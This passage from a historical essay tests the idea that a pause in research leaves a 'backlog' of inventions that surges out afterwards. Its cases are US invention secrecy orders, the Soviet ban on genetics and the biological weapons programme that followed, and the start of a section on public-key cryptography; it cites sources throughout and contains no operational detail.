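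It is less clear why the effect lasted fifteen years after most of the orders ended. Companies that had retrained their engineers and built laboratories for other work may not have wanted to pay to switch back. They may also have wanted to avoid new secrecy orders, which the government soon made a permanent part of patent law. Whatever the reason, large government contractors met the second condition for a dangerous backlog, that people able to use the inputs remain, but many of the small firms did not.

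### Whole fields after the release

New firms can replace those that leave, so the heavily restricted fields might still have surged as a whole. Gross compared the quarter of patent classes with the highest rates of secrecy with classes that had no secrecy orders. The restricted classes grew faster both before and during the war. Patenting in them dipped between 1946 and 1948 and then returned to its earlier trend, so these fields seem to have resumed their growth rather than caught up.

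The comparison is inconclusive because the dip may come from the end of military research rather than the end of secrecy. Gross does not claim to have identified a cause, because the restricted classes were already on a different path before the war. The government was also spending heavily on radar, synthetic materials and other military technologies. That spending supplied the growing inputs that a backlog needs, but makes it hard to say how these fields would have grown without secrecy orders. If military research had advanced them unusually far by 1945, a return to the earlier trend might hide some loss.

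Gross measured patents, words and products, but collected no data on accidents or precautions. Since follow-on invention did not visibly surge, it probably did not overwhelm safety practice in the released fields. This is an inference from the pace of invention, and it is weak evidence about nuclear technology, where the government kept control of both the patents and the materials.

### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

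Secrecy orders returned soon after the mass release. Officials at the meeting of August 1945 worried that using them in peacetime would slow progress and lead inventors to hide their work. But the wartime power to issue them lasted until the government formally ended the national emergency, and agencies used it again with the onset of the Cold War. *Invention Secrecy Act*, an article on a small online wiki, reports that nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951.

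In 1951, a peace treaty with Japan was approaching. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that peace would automatically have led to the disclosure of every invention still under a secrecy order. That year Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act, which made the power to issue these orders permanent and prevented a second mass release. This fits Heninger's suggestion that temporary restraints seldom end completely.

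Under the Act, an order lasts one year, and the agency that asked for it can renew it any number of times. Inventors can now appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks they are unlikely to succeed, since they may not know why officials chose their application. Most orders go to government employees and contractors, but some go to private inventors, as in 1978, when the Patent Office issued orders on encryption devices. The list of sensitive subjects is secret. The last version to become public in readable form, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar panels.

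These later secrecy orders allow a test without the effects of a world war. They also ended one at a time, and the citation records are complete. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that officials kept secret and later released.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the three economists studied the older public patents on which the secret ones had built. For example, two radar patents from 1980 might have equally many citations by 1985. That year, one inventor improves on the first and publishes the result, while another improves on the second and receives a secrecy order. If inventors learn from each improvement, work based on the second patent should then slow down. The main comparison is between 505 older patents whose successor stayed secret for more than three years and 1,244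 similar patents whose successor became public in the normal way.

The patents with a secret successor drew about 41% fewer citations while the secrecy order was in force, and 45% fewer when the count extends to five years after the release. Other methods give smaller losses for the same two periods. A statistical model better suited to counts gives 29% and 33%, and a measure based on the similarity of patent texts instead of citations implies about 24% and 28%. The gap does not close after the release under any of these methods.

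In the five years after secrecy ended, the patents with a secret successor gained another 1.34 citations each on average, about half the 2.51 gained by the comparison group. If there had been a backlog, the first group should have gained citations faster than the comparison group for a time. This result is worse than resuming the old pace, and worse than the return to normal that Gross found. Inventors may have committed themselves to other approaches in the meantime.

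Orders that lasted less than a year had no effect, as we would expect if secrecy caused the losses, because patents from that period took about two years to issue and nobody could have read them sooner. As in the Second World War, outsiders lost most. During the secrecy period, citations from firms without defence contracts fell by 0.9 against an average of 1.3, while those from defence contractors fell by 0.6 against an average of 2.2.

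The study is also limited because officials chose which inventions to suppress, and matching removes only the differences that appear in patent records. Inventors in sensitive fields may also have continued their work without applying for patents, or under secrecy orders of their own. De Rassenfosse and colleagues tried to rule this out by ignoring citations from any firm that had ever received a secrecy order, and the result hardly changed. They also point out that Gross could not observe the flow of knowledge during the war or immediately after it. Their own data cover both periods and show no burst either.

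Few new patent applications now receive secrecy orders, but the orders accumulate. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued one for roughly every 5,000 applications, compared with one in 25 during the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of official figures, lists 6,471 orders in force in September 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in the last of those years, almost three times the previous year's number. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for the 2025 fiscal year, with 18 new orders on private inventors.

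The government now lifts very few secrecy orders each year. It lifted 81 in the five fiscal years to September 2024, while about 6,000 remained in force. Releases at that rate could not produce a sudden burst of follow-on inventions, however many the orders are holding back.

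## Soviet genetics after the ban of 1948

The Soviet ban on genetics stopped research and drove out researchers, whereas American secrecy orders hid inventions from outsiders while most of the inventors kept working. During the ban, scientists abroad discovered the structure of DNA, began to read the genetic code, and published their results for anyone to use. Soviet biologists therefore had an unusually large backlog of ideas to import when the ban ended. But their field recovered slowly and was still well behind twenty years later.

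### What the state banned

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was one of the leading countries in genetics. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, his former student Nikolai Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers (Harper 2017, *Human genetics in troubled times and places*). Foreign geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories, and Soviet geneticists trained in America and Germany.

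The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rose by promising quick harvests to a government whose seizures of farms and grain had led to famine. His best-known technique was chilling the seeds of winter wheat so that farmers could sow them in spring. Earlier researchers had tried this without getting higher yields, but Lysenko claimed that it raised them and that the treated plants passed the change on to their offspring. He denied that genes exist and taught that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired, which would let a breeder "retrain" a crop in two or three years. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, add that he rejected statistics and blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

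Many geneticists died in the purges of 1936 to 1938, about a decade before the ban. In 1937 the authorities closed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics, and they later shot its director. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Other geneticists kept teaching, doing research and criticising Lysenko until 1948.

The ban came that summer, at a session of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, of which Lysenko was president. The session opened in Moscow on 31 July and lasted eight days, and about 700 people attended. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and from then on nobody could safely dispute it. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport,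 refused, lost his party membership, and took ten years to return to science.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities and colleges to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. The purge affected several thousand people, including those who were demoted or lost leadership posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and mutant strains, which are the lines of flies or plants with known mutations that geneticists work with. Losing the strains was serious because they can take years to breed.

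Some genetics research survived the ban. The Academy of Sciences, a separate body with its own research institutes, lost fewer people than the universities did. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai Vavilov's brother. He endorsed Lysenko in public, and in return the Party let him handle the Academy's purge internally. Leading plant breeders also kept using genetic methods while crediting Lysenko's methods for their results.

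### A ban that ended in stages

The ban began to weaken after Stalin died in March 1953. Between 1953 and 1955, two defenders of genetics headed the biology faculty at Leningrad State University, and biologists who had lost their posts in 1948 returned. Lectures on genetics resumed there in 1955.

That year more than 300 scientists, including leading nuclear physicists, signed a letter to the Party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as personal adviser to the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Criticising Lysenko remained unsafe.

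The physicists wanted geneticists because they knew little about how radiation affects heredity. Lysenko had no authority over the atomic energy program, so its directors could hire whomever they liked. In 1956 and 1957, scientists set up genetics laboratories inside the Academy's physics institutes.

The Academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia. In Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, an early staff member recalls that the founders put the less familiar word "cytology", the study of cells, first in the name as a disguise. After Khrushchev visited the site, a sign for a different institute replaced the one marking the institute's plot. Construction of its main building began elsewhere, and only in 1960.

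The first new genetics textbook since the ban appeared in 1963. In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, Lysenko's protector, from power, and genetics returned to the curriculum.

More than eleven years passed between Stalin's death and Khrushchev's fall in 1964, so the restraint on Soviet genetics did not end suddenly. An unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, so the restraint had not fully ended even in 1964.

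The backlog also helped to end the ban. According to *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, a history of the Novosibirsk institute's founding, physicists and biologists with links to defence made the rapid progress of molecular research their main argument to the Academy's governing body. The growing harm from falling behind united a group that wanted the ban lifted and was more powerful than the ban's supporters, contrary to Heninger's expectation that a ban's supporters would remain the stronger side.

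### Plenty of ideas and few geneticists

When Khrushchev fell in 1964, the structure of DNA had been known for eleven years and biologists abroad were close to deciphering the whole genetic code. This work was published openly, and the CIA's *Long-Range Capabilities of the Soviet Union in Major Scientific Fields 1957-67* (1959) reported that researchers at important Soviet centres could already see almost all foreign publications. The main input, ideas from abroad, had therefore kept growing throughout the suppression.

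The country was short of people who could use those ideas. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10% more scientists and technical professionals overall than the United States, but far fewer in the biological sciences. The agency rated Soviet capabilities in biological and agricultural research as generally low.

The Novosibirsk institute began with 25 staff in early 1958, only seven of whom had research degrees. Its first director, Nikolai Dubinin, had worked at a forestry institute after 1948. One of the geneticists who joined him had been managing a state farm, and another had become a pianist.

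They could still do the kind of genetics they had learned before the ban. In the summer of 1958 they produced sugar beet with four sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. By 1961 they had a strain with three sets, which raised yields by 15%. By 1972, according to Dubinin, farmers in the Kuban region were growing nearly all their beet from the institute's material. Breeders abroad had been making plants with extra sets of chromosomes since the 1930s, but in 1958 the Soviet institute responsible for sugar beet still condemned the method.

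This was catch-up growth on a small scale. Experts who had been barred from using a known method took about three years to get a useful result from it. The figures come from Dubinin, who was under pressure to prove that genetics was useful to farmers, so they may be too favorable.

Molecular biology was much harder to take up, because it had barely existed when these people trained. The early staff member remembers that nobody in the department called themselves a molecular biologist, and that it had three rooms, one each for cytologists, biochemists and physicists, equipped with microscopes, thermostats and instruments for slicing tissue.

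### Measures of the recovery

If Soviet geneticists had caught up quickly, scientists elsewhere should have begun to use their work. The National Academies' *Communication in the Life Sciences* gives an early baseline from a sample of 52,458 citations in American biochemistry and molecular biology publications in 1966. Of these, 4,839 were to British journals, 909 to West German ones and 372 to Japanese ones. Subtracting the other countries' citations from the total leaves 84 to Soviet journals, or about one in 620. A low count was likely even if Soviet genetics was recovering, because Lysenko had lost power less than two years before 1966 began and few American biologists read Russian.

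*The Russians Are Coming!* (Garfield, 1990) ranks the 100 Soviet scientists with the most citations to papers published between 1973 and 1988. The list includes 35 physicists, 32 life scientists, 30 chemists and three space scientists, although life scientists usually dominate such lists.

The list covers all the life sciences, but it names each person's institute, and few of the 32 seem to have worked mainly on heredity. Four were at the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow, including Georgi Georgiev, who ranked tenth. Only one scientist worked at an institute with "genetics" in its name, and he ranked 100th. Nobody on the list came from the Novosibirsk Institute of Cytology and Genetics.

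Institute names are only a rough guide to who studied genes, because biochemists study them too. The most-cited life scientist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, who also promoted a secret biological weapons programme, worked at an institute of bio-organic chemistry. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biochemist and historian of science, told Garfield that most of the citations came from Soviet publications, whose authors were almost obliged to cite influential people. If so, the citation counts probably overstate how much foreign scientists used the listed scientists' work.

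American scientists had a similar impression. The US National Intelligence Council's *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"* (1985) drew on interviews with nearly 100 of them. It described the Soviet contribution to biology, and to molecular biology in particular, as "significantly poorer" than in other fields. Most of those interviewed were physical scientists, so they may have known Soviet genetics only by reputation.

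The study also included exceptions. Western scientists regarded Soviet work on biophysical chemistry and protein structure as world-class, and three of the scientists on Garfield's list worked at the Institute of Protein Research. These subjects are close to physics and chemistry, which had kept most of their teachers and laboratories. This suggests the recovery went furthest where capable people had remained, although two examples are too few to prove it.

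American intelligence studies thus put biology among the weaker Soviet sciences in both 1959 and 1985. Soviet genetics may still have advanced in between, since molecular biology was moving very quickly in the West and a country had to make rapid progress just to stay the same distance behind. But catch-up growth would have narrowed the gap, and these assessments show little sign of that.

The ban caused Soviet research on human chromosomes to lose its lead and fall behind the West. By the mid-1930s, Soviet researchers had learned to spread human chromosomes apart with dilute solutions and to make blood cells divide, so that they could study a blood sample instead of tissue from bone marrow or testis. Harper estimates that they were at least 20 years ahead of the West. After the Moscow institute closed, the West overtook them. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, established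 that humans have 46 chromosomes, not 48 as biologists had believed for decades. Soviet human genetics began a "tenuous" revival only at the end of the 1960s.

### Why the geneticists did not catch up

Training new geneticists took years. A student who entered university in autumn 1965 would have finished a five-year first degree and a three-year research degree in 1973, the year Garfield's period begins. The first geneticists to train entirely after the ban would therefore have been beginners at the start of that period and in their early forties at its end. Most of the people who could have taught them had lost their posts in 1948, and some had died.

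Much of the revival of human genetics depended on one survivor, Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky. He had worked in Berlin until the end of the war, when Soviet authorities arrested him and put him in a camp. He was close to death when they released him to run a radiation research unit staffed by political prisoners. He later led a group at Obninsk, near Moscow, and three of his former students became the first three directors of the revived Moscow Medical Genetics Institute. Harper calls this a "founder effect", the geneticists' term for what happens when a population descends from a few individuals.

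After 1964, Lysenko's followers continued to run the agricultural academy and departments in agricultural colleges and several universities, where they trained new supporters. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session, was president of the academy from 1965 to 1978.

The way the Soviet Union organised science made these posts especially powerful. According to the National Intelligence Council, an institute's director decided which projects went ahead, who worked on them and who travelled abroad, and could easily keep the job for life. Medvedev adds that Soviet journals would not consider a paper without a formal letter from the director. A follower of Lysenko in such a post could therefore keep enforcing much of the ban within the institute after the government had dropped it.

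Discussing what had gone wrong was also difficult. Medvedev's history of Lysenko's rise and fall circulated only in underground copies. After an English translation appeared, the authorities confined Medvedev to a psychiatric hospital, and then expelled him while he was on a research visit to London.

Foreign knowledge may have been harder to use than the CIA had thought in 1959. In the 1980s, American scientists reported that access to journals varied greatly between institutes. Some Soviet researchers asked the Americans for copies of Soviet papers they could not get at home, and others did not know about relevant work in their own institute. Staff needed a supervisor's permission to use a photocopier. Such restrictions affected every field but did the most harm where researchers had the most to learn from abroad.

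### The effect on radiation safety

The Soviet ban weakened safety practice while it was still in force, by removing the people who understood a hazard in another field.

The Soviet atomic programme gave little or no attention to safety as it hurried to catch up with the West. In 1957 buried nuclear waste exploded at a secret site in the Urals and spread radiation over a wide area. The government needed to know what genetic damage to expect, but the purges had left almost nobody who could predict it. In the West, fear of radiation after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led governments to fund human genetics generously, and British radiation units helped develop new ways of analysing chromosomes.

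Harper suggests that the country was still badly prepared when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Gordon Laziuk, a geneticist in Minsk who kept a register of birth defects, went to Chernobyl at once and found only confusion and obstruction. This is one person's recollection, and official secrecy explains the obstruction better than a shortage of geneticists does. Staff at a molecular genetics institute in Moscow first learned that something was wrong when police took away the Geiger counters.

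### Fields and countries that fared better

Soviet scientists in every field worked with poor instruments, too few computers and restricted communication. Comparing genetics with physics helps to separate the effects of these handicaps from those of the ban. Party ideologists had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Physicists, who faced the same general handicaps, won seven of the ten Nobel Prizes that Garfield counts for Soviet scientists.

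But this comparison overstates how much the ban set back genetics, because physics was also the best-funded science in the country. Much of the best Soviet physics was theoretical, so it depended less on equipment. The National Intelligence Council found that Soviet experimental work was generally weaker than theory, and most genetics is experimental, so Soviet genetics would probably have fallen somewhat behind even without Lysenko.

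Chemistry is a fairer comparison. The Party rejected the theories of the American chemist Linus Pauling but did not ban the field. In 1959 the CIA considered Soviet chemistry definitely behind American work, by three to five years in basic organic chemistry. Yet Garfield's list later included almost as many Soviet chemists as life scientists, although life scientists usually dominate. This suggests that the weakness of Soviet biology was not simply due to money going to physicists. The ban on genetics can't explain all of it either, since by 1950 the campaign had spread to physiology, cytology and microbiology.

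German science suggests that losing people can hold back a field even when nobody forbids the research. In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed all Jewish university staff, and about 2,600 people left the country within a year. Harper writes that German science took generations to make up for the loss of talent, though the war and its aftermath must also have slowed the recovery.

Other countries in the Eastern Bloc adopted Lysenko's doctrine less thoroughly or gave it up sooner. Borinskaya and colleagues and Harper give these accounts:

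| Country | Fate of Lysenko's doctrine |
|---|---|
| East Germany | Gained little support; the country quietly returned to ordinary genetics years before the Soviet Union |
| Hungary | Biologists began to criticise it and undo its effects as early as 1953 |
| Poland | Articles in its favour disappeared from the mass media after 1956 |
| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists rejected it by the late 1950s; officially abandoned shortly before 1965 |
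| Romania | Survived until the mid-1960s |

Geneticists in these countries often found ways to keep working. In East Germany, the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe argued that Lysenko was bound to be right, and that only more evidence would convince the rest of the world. His group then repeated Lysenko's experiments under controlled conditions and consistently got the opposite results. *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists* reports that researchers elsewhere presented their genetics as radiation biology, and that doctors classed theirs as paediatrics or pathology.

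International contact also returned sooner in some places than in others. In 1965 many foreign geneticists came to Brno, in Czechoslovakia, to mark the centenary of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, and their visit helped restore the standing of Czechoslovak genetics. Stalin's government had cancelled the International Genetics Congress planned for Moscow in 1937, and the city did not host one until 1978.

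If Soviet genetics couldn't use its backlog because it had lost people, these countries should have recovered faster. The two histories don't describe a burst of discoveries in any of them, but they also don't measure how much geneticists there published, so a moderate burst could have gone unrecorded.

The milder cases are closer to a short pause in which researchers keep their jobs. The Soviet ban lasted sixteen years and followed a decade of arrests, so it is strong evidence that long, violent suppression can destroy a field's ability to use its backlog, but weak evidence about the effects of a brief, peaceful one. Hungary may offer the closest parallel, because its biologists began to undo the damage in 1953, only five years after the session in Moscow. Comparing their output of papers before and after that year with that of Western geneticists would test the backlog argument better than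 anything in the Soviet record.

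## How the effort to catch up in genetics fed Soviet biological weapons

Some Soviet biologists who wanted to catch up with the West got the money they needed from the armed forces. Seven years after Lysenko lost power, the government approved what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. It relied on the molecular genetics that Lysenko had kept out of Soviet laboratories. This is the closest historical case to a dangerous catch-up, but the danger came from the purpose of the science rather than the speed of its progress.

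Much of what outsiders know comes from Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who interviewed former weapons scientists for a history they published in 2012. Zilinskas later reconstructed the decisions behind the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). He had to infer a great deal, because the official documents are still secret and the people who talked had never had the clearance to know why the leadership acted as it did.

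### A programme the army considered closing

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in 1928, twenty years before the ban on genetics. By the late 1960s the programme was making little progress. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later said that commanders had considered ending it.

Zilinskas offers two explanations. Most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Lysenko's influence had made Soviet microbiology unproductive. Even in the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, also reports that Lysenko's doctrine did lasting damage to the weapons programme. So the ban on genetics at first slowed weapons development along with the rest of Soviet biology.

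### Ovchinnikov and the military card

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, was 30 when Lysenko fell and had joined the Communist Party two years earlier. In 1970 he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences, and soon afterwards he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Party's highest decision-making body. He had many contacts in the West, and Zilinskas infers that he feared Soviet bioscience would fall even further behind.

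Zilinskas calls Ovchinnikov's solution "playing the military card". In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Party's Central Committee that the country needed modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons, and that this would take the kind of long commitment that had produced the Soviet atomic bomb. According to one story, which may be apocryphal, he complained that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give "full support" if offered one weapon.

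The account of the memorandum comes second-hand from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, who had heard about the contents from friends in the Academy. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted power and money to distribute to scientists he favoured.

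He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the army's biological weapons directorate since 1954. Smirnov had to defend the programme against colleagues who thought it useless, and the new biology gave him a reason to keep it. Smirnov's support mattered because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence and its General Staff.

### The edicts of 1971 and 1974

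Leitenberg testified to the US Congress that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program at the end of 1971 (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). That year the leadership issued a top-secret edict that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories, but Smithson dates Biopreparat's founding to another decree in 1973.

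A public edict followed in 1974, promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. Zilinskas thinks the military decision made the edict possible, because the same techniques served both civilian and military purposes. Ovchinnikov had therefore won money for open research as well as for weapons.

The weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Smithson puts its workforce at about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. The genetics institute in Novosibirsk, by contrast, had started with a staff of 25. *Nuclear blindness* (1999), an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first fifteen years, or about 100 million a year. This was a large sum for biology but small compared with spending on nuclear weapons.

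Only part of the money went towards catching up in genetics. *Nuclear blindness* describes Biopreparat's main purpose as hiding weapons work behind a civilian front, and lists using genetic engineering as another of its missions. Some of the facilities were factories kept ready to produce weapons if a major war approached.

In April 1972, a few months after approving the expansion, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet programme breached the treaty from the time it took effect in March 1975. According to Leitenberg, a British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

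British and American officials raised the biological weapons programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but failed to end it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. Leitenberg says it remains unknown when, or whether, it fully closed.

### Other reasons for the expansion

The scientists' campaign to import new techniques is only one of six factors that Zilinskas identifies behind the leadership's decision. Another is the existing programme. The desire to catch up in genetics can't explain why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, because it had been developing them since 1928. In August 1967, before Ovchinnikov had much influence, the leadership issued a secret decree calling for preparations to match American work on chemical and biological weapons.

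The conflict with China gave the military another reason. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, and a senior Soviet officer recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the scientists interviewed thought that China was the intended target. But Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that a talk by Leitenberg left him with the impression that Soviet planners had not intended to use the weapons against China. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg listed China and Europe among the likely targets, because the weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The programme's purpose is still unclear, so it is hard to say how much China mattered.

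Soviet officials also distrusted the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. Zilinskas believes senior intelligence officials must have known otherwise. But Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win money for new weapons. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about possible future biological weapons. Soviet officers may have taken it for official policy, because such an article in a Soviet journal would have been.

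China and distrust of the United States help explain why the generals wanted to keep biological weapons, but not why they rebuilt the programme around molecular genetics. Ovchinnikov's campaign explains the choice of genetics better, and the timing supports this. The leadership approved the expansion before American scientists published the experiments of 1972 and 1973 that began genetic engineering. Soviet officers liked to copy Western technology, but in 1971 there was little to copy, so someone who understood the science had probably told them what was coming.

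Still, Ovchinnikov may have been less important than the evidence suggests. It comes mostly from civilian scientists, who knew far more about a famous colleague than about discussions in the General Staff. They also had a motive to describe the weapons as a way of getting money for science. The military was eager for Western technology, so it might well have taken up genetic engineering a few years later without him.

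### The American disinformation campaign

American intelligence may have made Soviet suspicions worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to claim that it still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

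Researchers disagree about whether the campaign had any effect. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their book. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of that book, the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the campaign had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

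He based this conclusion on interviews with former officials and scientists. He also noted that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American claims, though he acknowledged that the documents do not help answer the question. The omission is weak evidence about a decision the leadership had made some fifteen years earlier. The two views may also be compatible, since false reports could have confirmed what Soviet officials already believed without changing what they did.

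### Whether it would have happened without Lysenko

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have had biological weapons without Lysenko, but it is less clear that the programme would have been so large or based on molecular genetics. Wellerstein reports Leitenberg's view that biologists pushed for the expansion as a quick way to restart Soviet genetics after Lysenko. Without the ban, they would have had less catching up to do, and perhaps better civilian funding.

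However, scientists also seek military money in fields that nobody has suppressed. Wellerstein mentions that American oceanographers found during the Cold War that they could get funding by making their interests look relevant to submarine warfare. If Ovchinnikov mainly wanted power, as some of his colleagues thought, he would have had the same motive in a thriving field.

Stronger Soviet genetics research might have led to better weapons sooner. Lysenko's influence contributed to the poor results that led commanders to consider closing the programme in the 1960s. The ban therefore weakened the programme for years before it gave biologists a reason to expand it, and it could have increased or reduced the danger overall. Most plausibly, the ban affected the timing and size of the expansion, and the military would have wanted biological weapons anyway.

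This suggests that scientists in a field that has fallen behind may turn to military patrons to help it recover, a risk the backlog argument leaves out. The risk depends on other countries having moved ahead. Ovchinnikov could warn that the Pentagon was likely to make weapons with a science the Soviet Union lacked, but he would have had no foreign lead to point to if every country had suppressed genetics. The risk also depends on who controls the money, and in the Soviet Union weapons attracted more funding than medicines.

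### Slow results

The expansion was not the sudden burst that the backlog argument predicts. It began seven years after the ban ended and sixteen years after lectures on genetics resumed in Leningrad. According to Smithson, the council that supervised the programme did not approve Domaradskij's plan for genetically engineered weapons until 1975. Leitenberg notes that almost all the programme's lines of research followed work that the United States had begun before 1969.

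Leitenberg also says that in 1990 the stockpiles still held only traditional strains, not genetically modified ones. If so, nearly two decades of generous funding had not changed the weapons the Soviet Union had ready to use.

Smithson disagrees. She reports that some modified strains did become weapons and that one went into regular production. Much of her account relies on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. Wellerstein says in a comment below his article that Leitenberg thinks Alibek is right about some things and wrong about others. The disagreement matters more for judging how dangerous the programme became than how fast it moved, because Smithson agrees that its most ambitious work had not reached production when the money ran out in 1991, 27 years after Lysenko's fall.

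Secrecy probably contributed to the delay. The programme recruited some of the best graduates from leading universities, then told them not to discuss their work with scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Only a few trusted people could travel abroad. These restrictions were serious handicaps in a field that needed to learn from foreigners.

The programme may also have slowed the civilian recovery by taking scarce biologists out of open research. But it brought money to Academy institutes that did both civilian and military work, including Ovchinnikov's own. The sources don't show which effect was larger, but American scientists still considered Soviet biology weak in 1985.

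### Safety practice in secret laboratories

While Biopreparat was growing, Western biologists were writing safety rules for genetic engineering. They agreed on the main principles in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The US National Institutes of Health issued the first American guidelines in June 1976 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

The Soviet programme learned about these rules despite the secrecy. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article by the biologist Matthew Cobb, says that three Soviet scientists attended the conference and hid their links to the weapons programme. The organisers had excluded biological warfare from the agenda, partly on the grounds that the new treaty already dealt with it. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*,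 notes that the Soviet delegates were affable.

The programme also had much of the necessary equipment. Smithson, who has visited 16 of its facilities, describes sealed laboratories with filtered air, protective suits and isolation wards. Civilian laboratories had some rules. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, describes guidelines in Soviet Byelorussia that classed microbes by the danger they posed to workers and the public. But in February 1995, Down To Earth's *Genetic engineering* reported that the Russian government was still debating a law to control all genetic experiments.

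Secrecy prevented outside scrutiny. Researchers could not publish their mistakes or complain to a newspaper, and foreign inspectors could not visit. Western rules would have offered only limited protection, because they were meant to stop scientists from creating dangerous organisms by accident, and the Soviet government wanted such organisms.

The programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979 at a military complex in Sverdlovsk. Workers had failed to replace a ventilation filter, and the anthrax that escaped killed at least 68 people. The leak came from the production of a conventional agent that the Soviet military had been studying since 1928, so it can't be blamed on the effort to catch up in genetics. Smithson describes two other accidents, an outbreak after an outdoor test in 1971 and the death of a researcher in 1988, and neither involved a genetically modified strain. The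 authorities may have hidden other accidents.

The authorities hid the cause of the deaths at Sverdlovsk for thirteen years. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that they seized doctors' records and blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. According to Smithson, the meat story began ten days after the leak, when a district epidemiologist told it to doctors at the local hospitals.

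## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret and again in public

A ban on disclosure holds outsiders back only until they make the discovery themselves. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret. GCHQ did not disclose the method until December 1997. By then American academics had been publishing the same ideas for two decades, so outsiders learned almost nothing new from the disclosure.

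### Sharing a key with a stranger

A cipher uses a key, usually a long number, to turn a message into unreadable text. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient needed the same secret key and had to exchange it beforehand by a route no eavesdropper could reach. Armies had to deliver huge quantities of keys this way. Such an exchange is hardly possible for parties who have never met, such as a customer and an online shop.

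Public-key cryptography solves the problem by giving each person two related keys. Anyone may know a person's public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only that person has the private key that decrypts it. The best-known method is RSA, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Very small numbers can show how it works.

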